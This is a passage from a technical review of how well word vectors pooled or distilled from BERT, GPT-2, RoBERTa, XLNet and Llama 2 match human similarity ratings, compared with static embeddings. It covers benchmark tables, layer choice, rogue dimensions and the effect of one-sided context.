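| RG65 | 65, nouns | rated similarity of meaning from 0 to 4 | similarity |
| WordSim-353 (WS353) | 353, mostly nouns | rated closeness from 0 to 10 | a mixture |
| MEN | 3,000 | saw two pairs and chose the more related one | relatedness |
| SimLex-999 | 999 nouns, verbs and adjectives | rated similarity from 0 to 6, with instructions to disregard mere association | similarity |
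| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500, verbs | rated similarity as in SimLex-999 | similarity |

The instructions given to raters matter a good deal. *Clothes* and *closet* score 8 out of 10 in WordSim-353 but only about 2 in SimLex-999, after rescaling to ten points. WordSim-353 raters also had to treat opposites as similar, whereas SimLex-999 raters gave them low scores. A model that puts *clothes* near *closet* and *hot* near *cold* therefore does better on WordSim-353 and worse on SimLex-999.

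RG65 is nominally a similarity list, but many of its pairs are at the extremes, such as *gem* and *jewel* at one end and *noon* and *string* at the other, so a model that captures only relatedness can put them in the right order. People also agree about these pairs. Bommasani and colleagues report that the original scores correlated above 0.95 with ratings from additional people.

Chance also affects scores more on shorter lists. The standard error of a correlation ρ over n pairs is roughly (1 − ρ²) / √n, which at typical scores is about 0.06 for RG65, 0.03 for WordSim-353, 0.02 for SimLex-999 and 0.01 for SimVerb-3500. Two models scored on the same pairs share some of this error, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either score. Even so, a lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that one model is better on RG65, but strong evidence on SimVerb-3500.

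Static models did well on word-similarity lists before BERT. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli put these models' best correlations with human similarity ratings at around 0.8, comparable to the agreement between raters. Scores that high come from lists like MEN. Most models score between 0.3 and 0.55 on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, which leaves much more room for improvement.

### Pooling BERT's vectors over half a million sentences and more

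Bommasani and colleagues computed one vector per word in two steps. Suppose that the tokeniser splits a word into k subword tokens, and that in sentence c the model's vectors for these tokens are w₁ to wₖ. The first step combines them into one vector for the word in that sentence. The second combines the vectors from n sentences:

w(c) = f(w₁, …, wₖ)

w = g(w(c₁), …, w(cₙ))

For f they tried the average, the minimum, the maximum and simply the last token's vector, and for g the first three of these. (The minimum and maximum work position by position.) The average was best in both steps, so in practice the formulas become

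w(c) = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / k

w = (w(c₁) + … + w(cₙ)) / n

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, *kitten* splits into *kit* and *ten*. In one sentence their vectors are (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). In another they are (0, 4) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 3). Averaging the results from the two sentences gives *kitten* the pooled vector (1.5, 2.5). The procedure deliberately has no weights to train, so any knowledge of meaning in the result must come from BERT and not from the conversion.

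Bommasani and colleagues drew their sentences at random from English Wikipedia. Their four rating lists contain 2,005 different words, and they set a total number of sentences, N, for all these words together. An N of 10,000 gives about five sentences per word on average, and a million gives about 500. Because the sentences were drawn at random, common words got many more than rare ones. When N was small, some rare words got none, and the researchers gave BERT each of those words by itself.

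The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The number in brackets is the layer that did best on that list.

| Vectors | Sentences | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | – | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | – | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BERT base | 10,000 | 0.52 (1) | 0.68 (1) | 0.46 (1) | 0.30 (1) |
| BERT base | 100,000 | 0.70 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.35 (3) |
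| BERT base | 1 million | 0.72 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.51 (3) | 0.39 (4) |
| BERT large | 100,000 | 0.77 (2) | 0.72 (6) | 0.50 (1) | 0.37 (9) |
| BERT large | 1 million | 0.78 (2) | 0.73 (6) | 0.52 (15) | 0.43 (10) |

With 10,000 sentences, BERT base is behind word2vec on two lists, level on one and slightly ahead on SimLex-999. With a million, it is ahead on all four. The number of sentences alone can therefore change which model does better. The improvement from 10,000 to 100,000 sentences probably exaggerates the value of averaging itself, because the larger sample also includes rare words that appeared in none of the 10,000 sentences.

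BERT large with a million sentences beats word2vec by 0.08 on SimLex-999 and 0.06 on SimVerb-3500, several standard errors in both cases. It also leads by 0.10 on RG65 and 0.05 on WordSim-353, though the RG65 lead is less certain because that benchmark has so few word pairs.

The best layer moves upwards as the number of sentences grows. For BERT large on SimLex-999, it goes from layer 1 to layer 6, at 500,000 sentences, and then to layer 15. Bommasani and colleagues explain this by variance. If a word's vector in one sentence is the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the sentence, averaging over n sentences keeps the constant part and divides the variance of the other part by n. Higher layers absorb more from the context, so their sentence-dependent part is larger and they need more averaging. A layer with four times the variance of another needs four times as many sentences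 to reduce the noise to the same level.

This account fits the numbers, but the exact layers are less certain than the general trend. On SimLex-999, layer 15 with a million sentences scores only about 0.01 higher than layer 6 with half a million, which is less than one standard error. The curve may be flat over many layers, so that chance decides which one scores highest.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best layer for each list in the table after seeing the scores. BERT large has 25 sets of vectors, counting the input layer, so the highest of its 25 scores will somewhat overstate its performance, while word2vec has no layers to choose from. They therefore also report results for one fixed layer, with 500,000 sentences. Layer 6 of BERT large scores 0.75, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.41 on the four lists, still above word2vec on each. Choosing the best layer for each list instead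 would add at most 0.015. However, layer 1 of BERT base scores 0.355 on SimVerb-3500, slightly below word2vec's 0.364.

A more serious weakness is that Bommasani and colleagues trained no static vectors of their own. They used ready-made 300-dimensional vectors, with word2vec trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and GloVe on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire. They picked these because they were the most widely used and generally did best among the ready-made versions. Their result therefore shows that pooled BERT vectors beat the static vectors most people used in 2020, but not that they beat static vectors in general.

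### Six languages and five tasks

Vulić and colleagues asked whether the same holds outside English. They took a separate BERT base model for each of English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, and extracted vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words of each language. They compared these with static fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in the same language. One of their five tasks, lexical similarity, compares cosines with human ratings from Multi-SimLex, which is modelled on SimLex-999 and has 1,888 pairs in each of its languages. The study uses the English, Finnish, Chinese and Russian ratings, so it has no similarity results for German or Turkish.

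The other four tasks test knowledge of words without asking anyone for a rating:

- solving analogies in English (*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?), by searching for the word whose vector is nearest to c − a + b
- translating single words between languages, after learning a mapping from 5,000 known translations
- finding documents in one language with a query in another
- classifying pairs of words as synonyms, opposites, kind and example, part and whole, or unrelated, with a small neural network that takes the vectors as input

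The best BERT vectors beat fastText on similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese but not in Russian. They also beat fastText on analogies and on relation classification, which included German. In German, the relation classifier scored 0.68 with BERT's vectors, 0.60 with fastText's and 0.51 with vectors of random numbers, since the network can learn something from the labels alone. BERT's advantage over random vectors was therefore nearly twice fastText's. In English, the classifier scored 0.72 with BERT's vectors, 0.66 with fastText's and 0.47 with random ones.

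FastText scored higher than BERT on both cross-lingual tasks. In word translation, fastText averaged 0.45 over ten language pairs, and BERT's best average was 0.41. In document search, the averages over six pairs were 0.15 for fastText and 0.11 for BERT. Vulić and colleagues suggest that a linear mapping between languages, which works for static vectors, may work less well for BERT's. If so, the problem would be with the mapping and not with how the vectors represent meaning within each language.

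As in the German experiment, the comparison is not perfectly even. FastText had a single version, while each BERT model had up to 24 ways of extracting vectors, and the models had learned from different texts. The amount of text made a difference in a side experiment with two Italian BERTs, where training on 81 gigabytes instead of 13 raised the word-translation score from 0.548 to 0.572.

Still, the many extraction methods make this the most useful study of how to get a good word vector out of BERT. The lower layers did best nearly everywhere. With words fed in alone, the average of the lower half of the network scored 0.561 on similarity and the average of the upper half only 0.218. Part of that enormous gap comes from the unnatural one-word input, because pooling over up to 100 sentences makes the upper layers much less bad. In English the single layers then gave these correlations with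 the ratings:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Averaging the vectors of several lower layers worked better than using any one layer, though in English only slightly (0.518 against 0.513). BERT large raised the English score to 0.531. Vulić and colleagues also found that including the markers BERT adds at the start and end of each text made results worse.

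In their experiment on forty German nouns, Iaia and colleagues took BERT's vectors from the input layer, which in the table is almost as good as the best single layer in English and only 0.02 behind it in Finnish. If German behaves similarly, this choice hurt BERT's results little, and the large lead of word2vec and fastText in that experiment needs another explanation. The evidence is indirect, since an odd-one-out task on forty nouns from one cluster is a different test from ratings of 1,888 varied pairs.

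Using more sentences helped less than it did for Bommasani and colleagues. Going from 10 to 100 sentences per word brought consistent but very small gains. In word translation, for example, the average score for one setting rose from 0.404 to 0.406, while words entered without a sentence scored 0.398. The source of the sentences may partly explain this. For English, German and Finnish, they came from European Parliament debates, where words like *mug* or *kitten* are probably rare, and the researchers used the word alone when they found no sentence containing it.

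Multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages, did much worse than the models trained on one language. Its best average for word translation was 0.28, against 0.41 for the single-language models. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a model of the same size has less room for each language's vocabulary when it must cover a hundred languages. A poor result from a multilingual model is therefore weak evidence about contextual vectors in general.

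### Forty-four static models against BERT

A much larger comparison, published in 2022, reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 44 static models, all trained for the study on 3.9 billion tokens of British web pages and English Wikipedia, roughly as much text as BERT learned from. The models combined ten algorithms with several definitions of a word's context: the two nearest words on either side, the ten nearest, the words linked to it by grammar, or the whole document. The algorithms included skip-gram, CBOW, fastText and GloVe, as well as older methods that count how often words occur together and, in most cases, compress the resulting table.

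The settings came from the recommendations of earlier studies, not from a search on the test data. For example, negative sampling used 15 noise words per real pair instead of the usual default of 5. No static model was best everywhere. Skip-gram and fastText had the best average ranks, but the difference from compressed counts was often not significant. Increasing the vectors from 300 to 2,000 numbers made almost no difference.

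They used BERT large and sampled up to ten sentences per word, each 4 to 21 tokens long, from the text they had trained the static models on. They built three versions of the vectors, using the sum of four early layers (2 to 5), the sum of the last four layers, and the last layer alone. Summing layers instead of averaging them changes only a vector's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity.

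One study compared BERT with static models on 25 data sets for similarity, relatedness, synonyms, categories and analogies. The best static model beat the best BERT version on most of them, sometimes by about 20 points out of 100. BERT was ahead on SimLex-999 and on three analogy sets, where the differences were not significant. On two of those analogy sets, it benefited from grammatical features such as plurals and verb endings. Of the three BERT versions, the one that used only the last layer did worst.

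BERT was weaker on relatedness. Its last four layers did better on similarity, synonyms and categories, while its early layers did better on relatedness. Vulić and colleagues, by contrast, found that the top layers did poorly on similarity. One study used BERT large and the other BERT base, and their sentences differed in length and source, but nobody has isolated the cause of the disagreement. Using the lower layers is a sensible default for the smaller model, but not a firm rule.

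The researchers also used RSA to compare the models with each other, without human ratings, on 100 random sets of 1,000 words. The average correlation between two models was 0.15. Agreement was higher for common words, with a correlation of 0.44 for the 1,000 most frequent words and 0.17 for words that occurred between 100 and 500 times in the training text. The models disagreed more on nouns than on verbs or adjectives.

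Benchmark results are unstable partly because the lists cover so few words. MEN has 3,000 pairs but only 751 different words, too few to represent a vocabulary of several hundred thousand. A ranking of models on one list may not hold for rarer words or for another selection of nouns.

### Were the earlier static vectors too weak?

The 44-model comparison attributes BERT's win in earlier work to weak static baselines. Its BERT scores were similar to those of Bommasani and colleagues, at 0.55 against 0.52 on SimLex-999 and 0.40 against 0.43 on SimVerb-3500. But the word2vec vectors used in 2020, which scored 0.44 on SimLex-999 and 0.36 on SimVerb-3500, were worse than the best of the 44 models.

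Ten short sentences per word may be too few to show BERT at its best, but that cannot explain gaps of 20 points. Bommasani and colleagues found steady gains from more sentences. For BERT large, going from about 50 sentences per word to about 500 raised its score by 0.06 on SimVerb-3500, which could matter on a verb list where BERT and static vectors are close, but by at most 0.02 on the other three lists. BERT's 0.55 on SimLex-999 with ten sentences per word is also higher than anything Bommasani and colleagues got from it with a million sentences in total.

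The other reply is that the contest set the best of 44 static models against the best of three BERT versions, separately for each data set. Suppose all 47 were equally good and their scores on WordSim-353 differed only by chance, with a standard error of 0.03. On average, the best of 44 would be about 2.2 standard errors above the mean and the best of three about 0.8, so the static side would lead by roughly 0.04. The real advantage from luck must be smaller, because the models are scored on the same word pairs and many of the 44 were too weak to compete for the top score. But the static side also benefits, regardless of luck, if one static model is good at relatedness and another at categories, because it gets both strengths, while anyone who has to choose a single set of vectors cannot.

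One comparison in the study uses the same static model throughout. On analogies about meaning, such as countries and capitals, fastText with a narrow window and 300 dimensions got 69% right and BERT's last four layers got 55%. On grammatical analogies from the same collection, fastText got 73% and BERT 71%. So at least on analogies, the static lead doesn't depend entirely on switching static models between data sets.

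Gupta and Jaggi provide a separate check. They trained skip-gram, CBOW and sent2vec on 54 million sentences from English Wikipedia. Sent2vec is a relative of CBOW that predicts a word from the rest of the sentence and can also learn vectors for short phrases. They tried many settings and kept those with the best average on the five rating lists. The fifth list, RW-2034, consists of pairs with rare words. The chosen skip-gram and CBOW models use pieces of words and are in effect fastText. They then pooled BERT's vectors over the same Wikipedia text, so there was no shortage of sentences.

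| Vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RW-2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| CBOW | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| sent2vec | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| BERT base, pooled, best layer per list | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Tuned static vectors beat pooled BERT on RG65 and WordSim-353 but lose to it on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. BERT large scores 0.77 on RG65 and 0.73 on WordSim-353, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The static models' settings and BERT's layer were both chosen using the test lists, which helped both kinds of model. With a single layer for all five lists, pooled BERT base averages 0.543, about the same as skip-gram (0.541) and a little worse than sent2vec (0.556).

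This partly supports the diagnosis of weak baselines. Static models' scores on WordSim-353 range from 0.50 to 0.74, and the ready-made fastText vectors that Gupta and Jaggi also tested score 0.60. The choice of static model therefore matters more on this list than the choice between static vectors and BERT, so the result of comparing BERT with one ready-made set of static vectors depends mostly on how good that set is.

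But the diagnosis fails for SimVerb-3500. BERT's lead of 0.09 over sent2vec is the clearest difference in the table, because the list is long and chance affects it little. Yet a static model won on this list in the 44-model comparison, and it must have scored at least 0.40 to match BERT. This may be because that comparison included models that define context by grammatical links, while Gupta and Jaggi tested no such models. A verb's subject and object are better evidence of its meaning than whichever words happen to be nearby.

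### Why BERT does best where raters ignore association

SimLex-999 is the only set of ratings on which pooled BERT vectors did about as well as static vectors or better in all these English comparisons. The most likely reason is that BERT's vectors reflect similarity more than relatedness. Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, reached the same conclusion using vectors of single occurrences instead of pooled ones. In both BERT and the older contextual model ELMo, the relations between vectors were closer to similarity than to relatedness.

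BERT's training objective suggests a mechanism. To fill the gap in *she drank from her ___*, BERT must predict words that fit that exact position. *Cup* and *mug* fit but *coffee* doesn't, so training favours similar vectors for *cup* and *mug*. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words without regard to their order, and *cup* and *coffee* have many neighbours in common, so their vectors can end up similar too. Static models with narrow windows or grammatical contexts behave somewhat like BERT, because they too favour words that can replace each other. In the 44-model comparison, grammatical contexts did better than a ten-word window on similarity ratings. None of these studies tested the mechanism directly, for instance by training the same network with and without word order, so it remains a plausible guess.

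If pooled BERT vectors reflect similarity more than static vectors do, and static vectors reflect association more, that would explain why static vectors lead on WordSim-353 and other relatedness lists. It would also explain why BERT's advantage is largest where raters were told to disregard association. In the odd-one-out task, people could group words by association, so a model that favours similarity has no special advantage.

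### Static vectors trained on BERT's output

Pooling is only one way to get static vectors from a contextual model, and probably not the best. Gupta and Jaggi use *distillation*, training a static vector for each word with BERT as the teacher. An earlier paper, *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (2019), used contextual vectors to train static ones and reported the best results on a range of benchmarks.

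The method takes over the negative-sampling objective of word2vec and changes one ingredient. Where CBOW averages the static vectors of the surrounding words, Gupta and Jaggi average the vectors that BERT's last layer produces for the sentence. Call this average e. For a word with static vector u, and random noise words with vectors n₁ to nₖ, training minimises

log(1 + exp(−e · u)) + log(1 + exp(e · n₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(e · nₖ))

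These are word2vec's terms with the sign reversed, since training minimises them. With *my dog is hairy*, training pulls the vector of *dog* towards BERT's average for the sentence and pushes the vectors of ten random words away from it. BERT's weights stay fixed. The result is a table of static vectors learned from contexts that a transformer has processed.

The average e includes BERT's vector for *dog* itself, so the context already contains some information about the word it is used to predict. Gupta and Jaggi accept this flaw for speed, because hiding the word would require BERT to process the sentence once for every word in it. In a second version, BERT reads a whole paragraph at a time, but the average still covers only the sentence.

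The paragraph version, with BERT base as teacher, scores as follows beside the strongest competitors from the earlier table.

| Vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RW-2034 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sent2vec | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| BERT base, pooled, one layer | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| BERT base, distilled | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

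The distilled vectors do best on every list except RG65, which has only 65 pairs. They do well on both relatedness and verbs, even though Gupta and Jaggi tuned the settings of the static models but not those of the distillation. More text kept improving the distilled vectors after the pooled vectors had levelled off. Distillation was also faster, taking 15 to 18 hours on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of up to 750,000 words, while pooling vectors for just the 2,005 benchmark words took about three days.

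These vectors came from BERT's last layer, which was the worst choice in the 44-model comparison and close to the worst for Vulić and colleagues. That layer must therefore contain information about word meaning that simple averaging and cosine similarity fail to capture. This weakens any argument that a low pooled score shows the model lacks knowledge.

The ranking of contextual models also depends on how word vectors are extracted from them. In Gupta and Jaggi's tests, pooling from one layer for all word lists gives GPT-2 and BERT base nearly equal averages, 0.537 and 0.543, while RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, leads with 0.560. With distillation from paragraphs, GPT-2's average rises to 0.62, ahead of BERT's 0.60 and just behind RoBERTa's 0.63.

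## Why BERT's word vectors fit human judgements better than GPT-2's

In most comparisons, BERT's word vectors match human judgements better than GPT-2's, as they did for the forty German nouns. The size of the lead depends heavily on how researchers extract the vectors, and in one set of English tests it disappears. There is fairly good evidence for two causes, both of which follow from training GPT-2 to predict the next token: GPT-2 uses only the text to the left of a word, and its upper layers mainly serve to predict the next word. GPT-2 also has a few oversized dimensions that distort its cosine similarities, but so does BERT. The evidence that larger models fit human judgements better is mixed.

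### How large the lead is

The widest gap is in Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. To get one vector per word, Ethayarajh collected the word's contextual vectors from one layer and took their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The layer 1 vectors correlated with the SimLex-999 ratings at 0.315 for BERT and 0.174 for GPT-2. On MEN, BERT scored 0.200 and GPT-2 0.012, about what random vectors would score. GPT-2's upper layers did about as badly. GPT-2 came close to BERT only on a list of rare words (0.183 against 0.208), where it was slightly ahead of fastText (0.176).

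These scores are low for every model. GloVe gets 0.194 on SimLex-999 here but 0.37 in the tests by Bommasani and colleagues, probably because Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts, so many benchmark words were missing. Using the principal component may also have hurt GPT-2 in particular. Averaging a word's vectors keeps what they have in common, but the direction in which they vary most can reflect whichever dimensions have the largest values, and some of GPT-2's dimensions have very large values.

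Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences gives a smaller gap between BERT and GPT-2. In the tests by Bommasani and colleagues, BERT base scores 0.50 on SimLex-999 and the smallest GPT-2 scores 0.45. *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* averaged each model's last-layer output over 57 million Wikipedia sentences and found no gap on SimLex-999. It also compared the models' input-layer vectors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Context-to-Vector with Graph Retrofitting to Improve Word Embeddings*, reuse these figures and add a test in which they fed in each word alone. These last two papers share two authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

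| How the vectors were made | Source | SimLex-999: BERT / GPT-2 | WS353: BERT / GPT-2 | MEN: BERT / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component, layer 1 | Ethayarajh | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.01 |
| Average, best layer | Bommasani and colleagues | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.64 | – |
| Average, last layer | *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
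| Input layer | *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.70 |
| Word fed in alone | Zheng and colleagues | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.22 / 0.26 |

The last-layer comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, whose lower layers usually do better on similarity. BERT's averaged vectors also solve 59% of analogies, against 37% for GPT-2's. But the input-layer comparison doesn't depend on choosing a favourable layer, and there GPT-2 ties with BERT on SimLex-999 and scores much higher on the other two lists. Bommasani and colleagues also found that GPT-2's best layer for WordSim-353 was the input layer.

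In the German experiment, Iaia and colleagues took word vectors from the input layer of every model, and GPT-2 came last with 0.14. The English results show that such a low score is not typical of GPT-2's input vectors, so the cause is more likely to be the German model, its tokeniser or the choice of nouns.

### Nine models and the effect of size

Bommasani and colleagues ran the same test on nine models, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, about 50 per word. Besides BERT and GPT-2, they tested RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT base. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets.

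| Model | Layers | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| BERT | 24 | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.516 (1) | 0.640 (0) | 0.455 (2) | 0.313 (6) |
| GPT-2 | 24 | 0.533 (1) | 0.683 (0) | 0.451 (3) | 0.306 (0) |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.660 (0) | 0.692 (0) | 0.510 (0) | 0.421 (0) |
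| RoBERTa | 24 | 0.709 (7) | 0.656 (6) | 0.496 (0) | 0.380 (0) |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.624 (1) | 0.663 (0) | 0.519 (1) | 0.404 (3) |
| XLNet | 24 | 0.652 (3) | 0.702 (3) | 0.550 (6) | 0.455 (3) |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 0.725 (1) | 0.716 (1) | 0.508 (0) | 0.321 (1) |

GPT-2 scores lower than the BERT model of the same depth on all four lists. The widest gap, 0.18 between the smaller models on RG65, is the least reliable, because RG65 has only 65 pairs and the gap shrinks to 0.01 in the last-layer averages that Zheng and colleagues report (0.80 for GPT-2 and 0.81 for BERT). The gaps on the two long lists are smaller, about 0.04 to 0.06, but more reliable.

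The larger BERT and the larger XLNet beat their smaller versions on all four lists, though BERT's gains are tiny except on RG65. The larger RoBERTa does worse than the smaller one on three lists, and its loss of 0.04 on SimVerb-3500 is too large to be explained by chance. The larger GPT-2 does better than the smaller one on RG65 and WordSim-353, and worse by less than 0.01 on the other two lists. DistilBERT, the smallest model, beats the 12-layer BERT on three lists, but by margins that chance could easily explain.

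The larger models benefit slightly from having more layers to pick the best from, but 50 sentences per word may be too few for their upper layers. With a million sentences in total, BERT large's lead over BERT base on SimVerb-3500 grew from 0.02 to 0.03.

So size helps in some families. The German BERTs fit this pattern, as does the finding that models with longer vectors match human similarity judgements better. But there is no sign that size helps masked models in particular. XLNet, which improved most consistently with size, is autoregressive, while RoBERTa, which got worse, is masked. Even the 24-layer GPT-2 scores below the 12-layer BERT on every list.

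### A few dimensions that dominate the cosine

GPT-2's vectors are strongly anisotropic. Ethayarajh measured this with the average cosine between random words in different sentences, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 this average is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of most random words point in almost the same direction.

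A raw cosine therefore means little until one subtracts this baseline. Ethayarajh did so for a measure called self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's own vectors w₁ to wₙ from n different sentences:

SelfSim(w) = Σ cos(wⱼ, wₖ) / (n² − n)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sentences j and k. A self-similarity of 0.95 means that context hardly changes the word's vector if random words have an average cosine of 0, but if they average 0.99, it means that the word's own vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. After subtracting this average, Ethayarajh found the lowest self-similarity in GPT-2, with values near 0 in the last layer. This suggested that GPT-2's vectors depend so much on the sentence that no single vector can summarise them well.

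Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this to a few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. Across 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, one of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer contributed 76% of the average cosine, and three together contributed 97%. In word2vec, the largest contribution was 3%. They call these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions".

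A position with a large value does little harm if the value is the same for every word, but it does harm if the value varies a lot. In this invented example, the first two positions carry the meaning and are (2, 1) for *cup*, (1, 2) for *mug* and (−2, 1) for *justice*. The table shows how the cosines change when a third position with much larger values is added.

| Pair | First two positions only | Third position is 30 for all words | Third position is 30, but 10 for *mug* | After standardising |
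|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup – mug | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.50 |
| cup – justice | −0.60 | 0.991 | 0.991 | −0.33 |

With a constant third position, both cosines are close to 1, but *mug* is still nearer to *cup* than *justice* is. When the third position varies, *justice* is nearer. The last column shows the effect of standardising, which means subtracting each position's average over a large body of text and dividing by its standard deviation. If the third position averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other two average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the vectors become (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (−2, 1, 1), and *mug* is again nearer to *cup*.

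Timkey and van Schijndel standardised pooled vectors from BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, using 200 to 500 sentences per word and the same four rating lists as Bommasani and colleagues. Standardising improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers, where there was little to correct. The last layers, which had matched the ratings poorly, now did as well as the middle layers or better. The original vectors therefore already contained the information, but plain cosines did not reflect it.

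Simpler corrections are less reliable. Subtracting the average alone helped in most layers but not in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Removing the seven strongest principal components also failed in GPT-2's last layer. Replacing the values with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardising. Many researchers now routinely apply some correction. For example, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average before computing cosines for eight newer autoregressive models.

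Rogue dimensions also explain some of the results in the first table. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, any two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A word given to GPT-2 on its own is always in first position, which helps to explain GPT-2's poor scores in that test. BERT's poor scores there need another explanation, because BERT puts a marker before the first word.

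Rogue dimensions do not explain why BERT is ahead, because BERT has them too. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three largest from each layer and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained. In layer 6, the remaining dimensions explained 68% for GPT-2 and 34% for BERT, and in the last layer 23% and 21%. By this measure, BERT's cosines are distorted at least as much as GPT-2's in every layer above the input. However, the measure uses random tokens, including full stops, and the distortion may be milder for pooled vectors of ordinary nouns and verbs.

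Removing the five largest dimensions also weakens Ethayarajh's explanation. Without them, a word's vectors from different sentences were clearly more alike than the vectors of random words in every layer of every model, including GPT-2. GPT-2's vectors therefore depend less on the sentence than it appeared from the raw cosines.

### Context on one side only

GPT-2 and XLNet are both autoregressive, meaning they predict one token after another. GPT-2 goes from left to right, but XLNet is trained to predict the tokens in a random order. For *my dog is hairy*, the order might be *hairy*, *my*, *dog*, *is*, in which case XLNet predicts *dog* from *my* on its left and *hairy* on its right. If GPT-2's vectors fit human judgements worse than BERT's because GPT-2 predicts one token after another, XLNet's should fit them as badly as GPT-2's.

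XLNet is autoregressive like GPT-2, but it learns from context on both sides of a word. The 12-layer XLNet scores higher than the 12-layer GPT-2 on all four lists of human judgements. It also scores higher than BERT on SimLex-999 (0.519 against 0.501) and SimVerb-3500 (0.404 against 0.349), but lower on RG65 and WordSim-353. This suggests that GPT-2's vectors fit less well because it uses only the preceding context. However, XLNet was trained on about 33 billion tokens, ten times as many as BERT, and that alone could have raised its scores.

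Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested one-sided context more directly by changing only the input. They used Llama 2, a 32-layer autoregressive model from Meta, and a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer counts as "yes" if the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeds a threshold set on separate examples. In *the bank of the river*, Llama 2's vector for *bank* contains nothing about the river, because it comes before *river*. So they wrote the sentence twice in a row and took the vector of the second *bank*, which has the whole sentence to its left.

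| Percentage correct on 1,400 pairs | Raw vectors | Standardised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, sentence written twice | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| BERT large | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2, with a prompt asking for the meaning | 71.1 | 72.7 |

Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 80%. With standardised vectors, repeating the sentence closes 4.5 points of the 7.4-point gap between Llama 2 and BERT large. Verbs gained slightly more than nouns (6.9 points against 5.9), perhaps because more of them start a sentence, with no words to their left. Standardising raised both models by about three points, so the gap between them barely changed (6.9 points before and 7.4 after), which also supports the conclusion about rogue dimensions.

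One-sided context therefore accounts for more than half of the gap on this test. It probably matters less for ratings of single words, because those tests average a word's vectors over many sentences, and the words to its left across those sentences give a good deal of information about its meaning. One-sided context can affect input-layer vectors, such as those in the German experiment, only through training.

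### Upper layers that predict the next word

The two models are also trained to predict different tokens from the same position. In *my dog is hairy*, GPT-2's last layer uses its vector at *dog* to predict *is*, while BERT's last layer uses its vector at *dog* to predict *dog* itself, at least when *dog* is one of the tokens BERT must predict. Information about *dog* should therefore fade towards the top of GPT-2 and persist in BERT.

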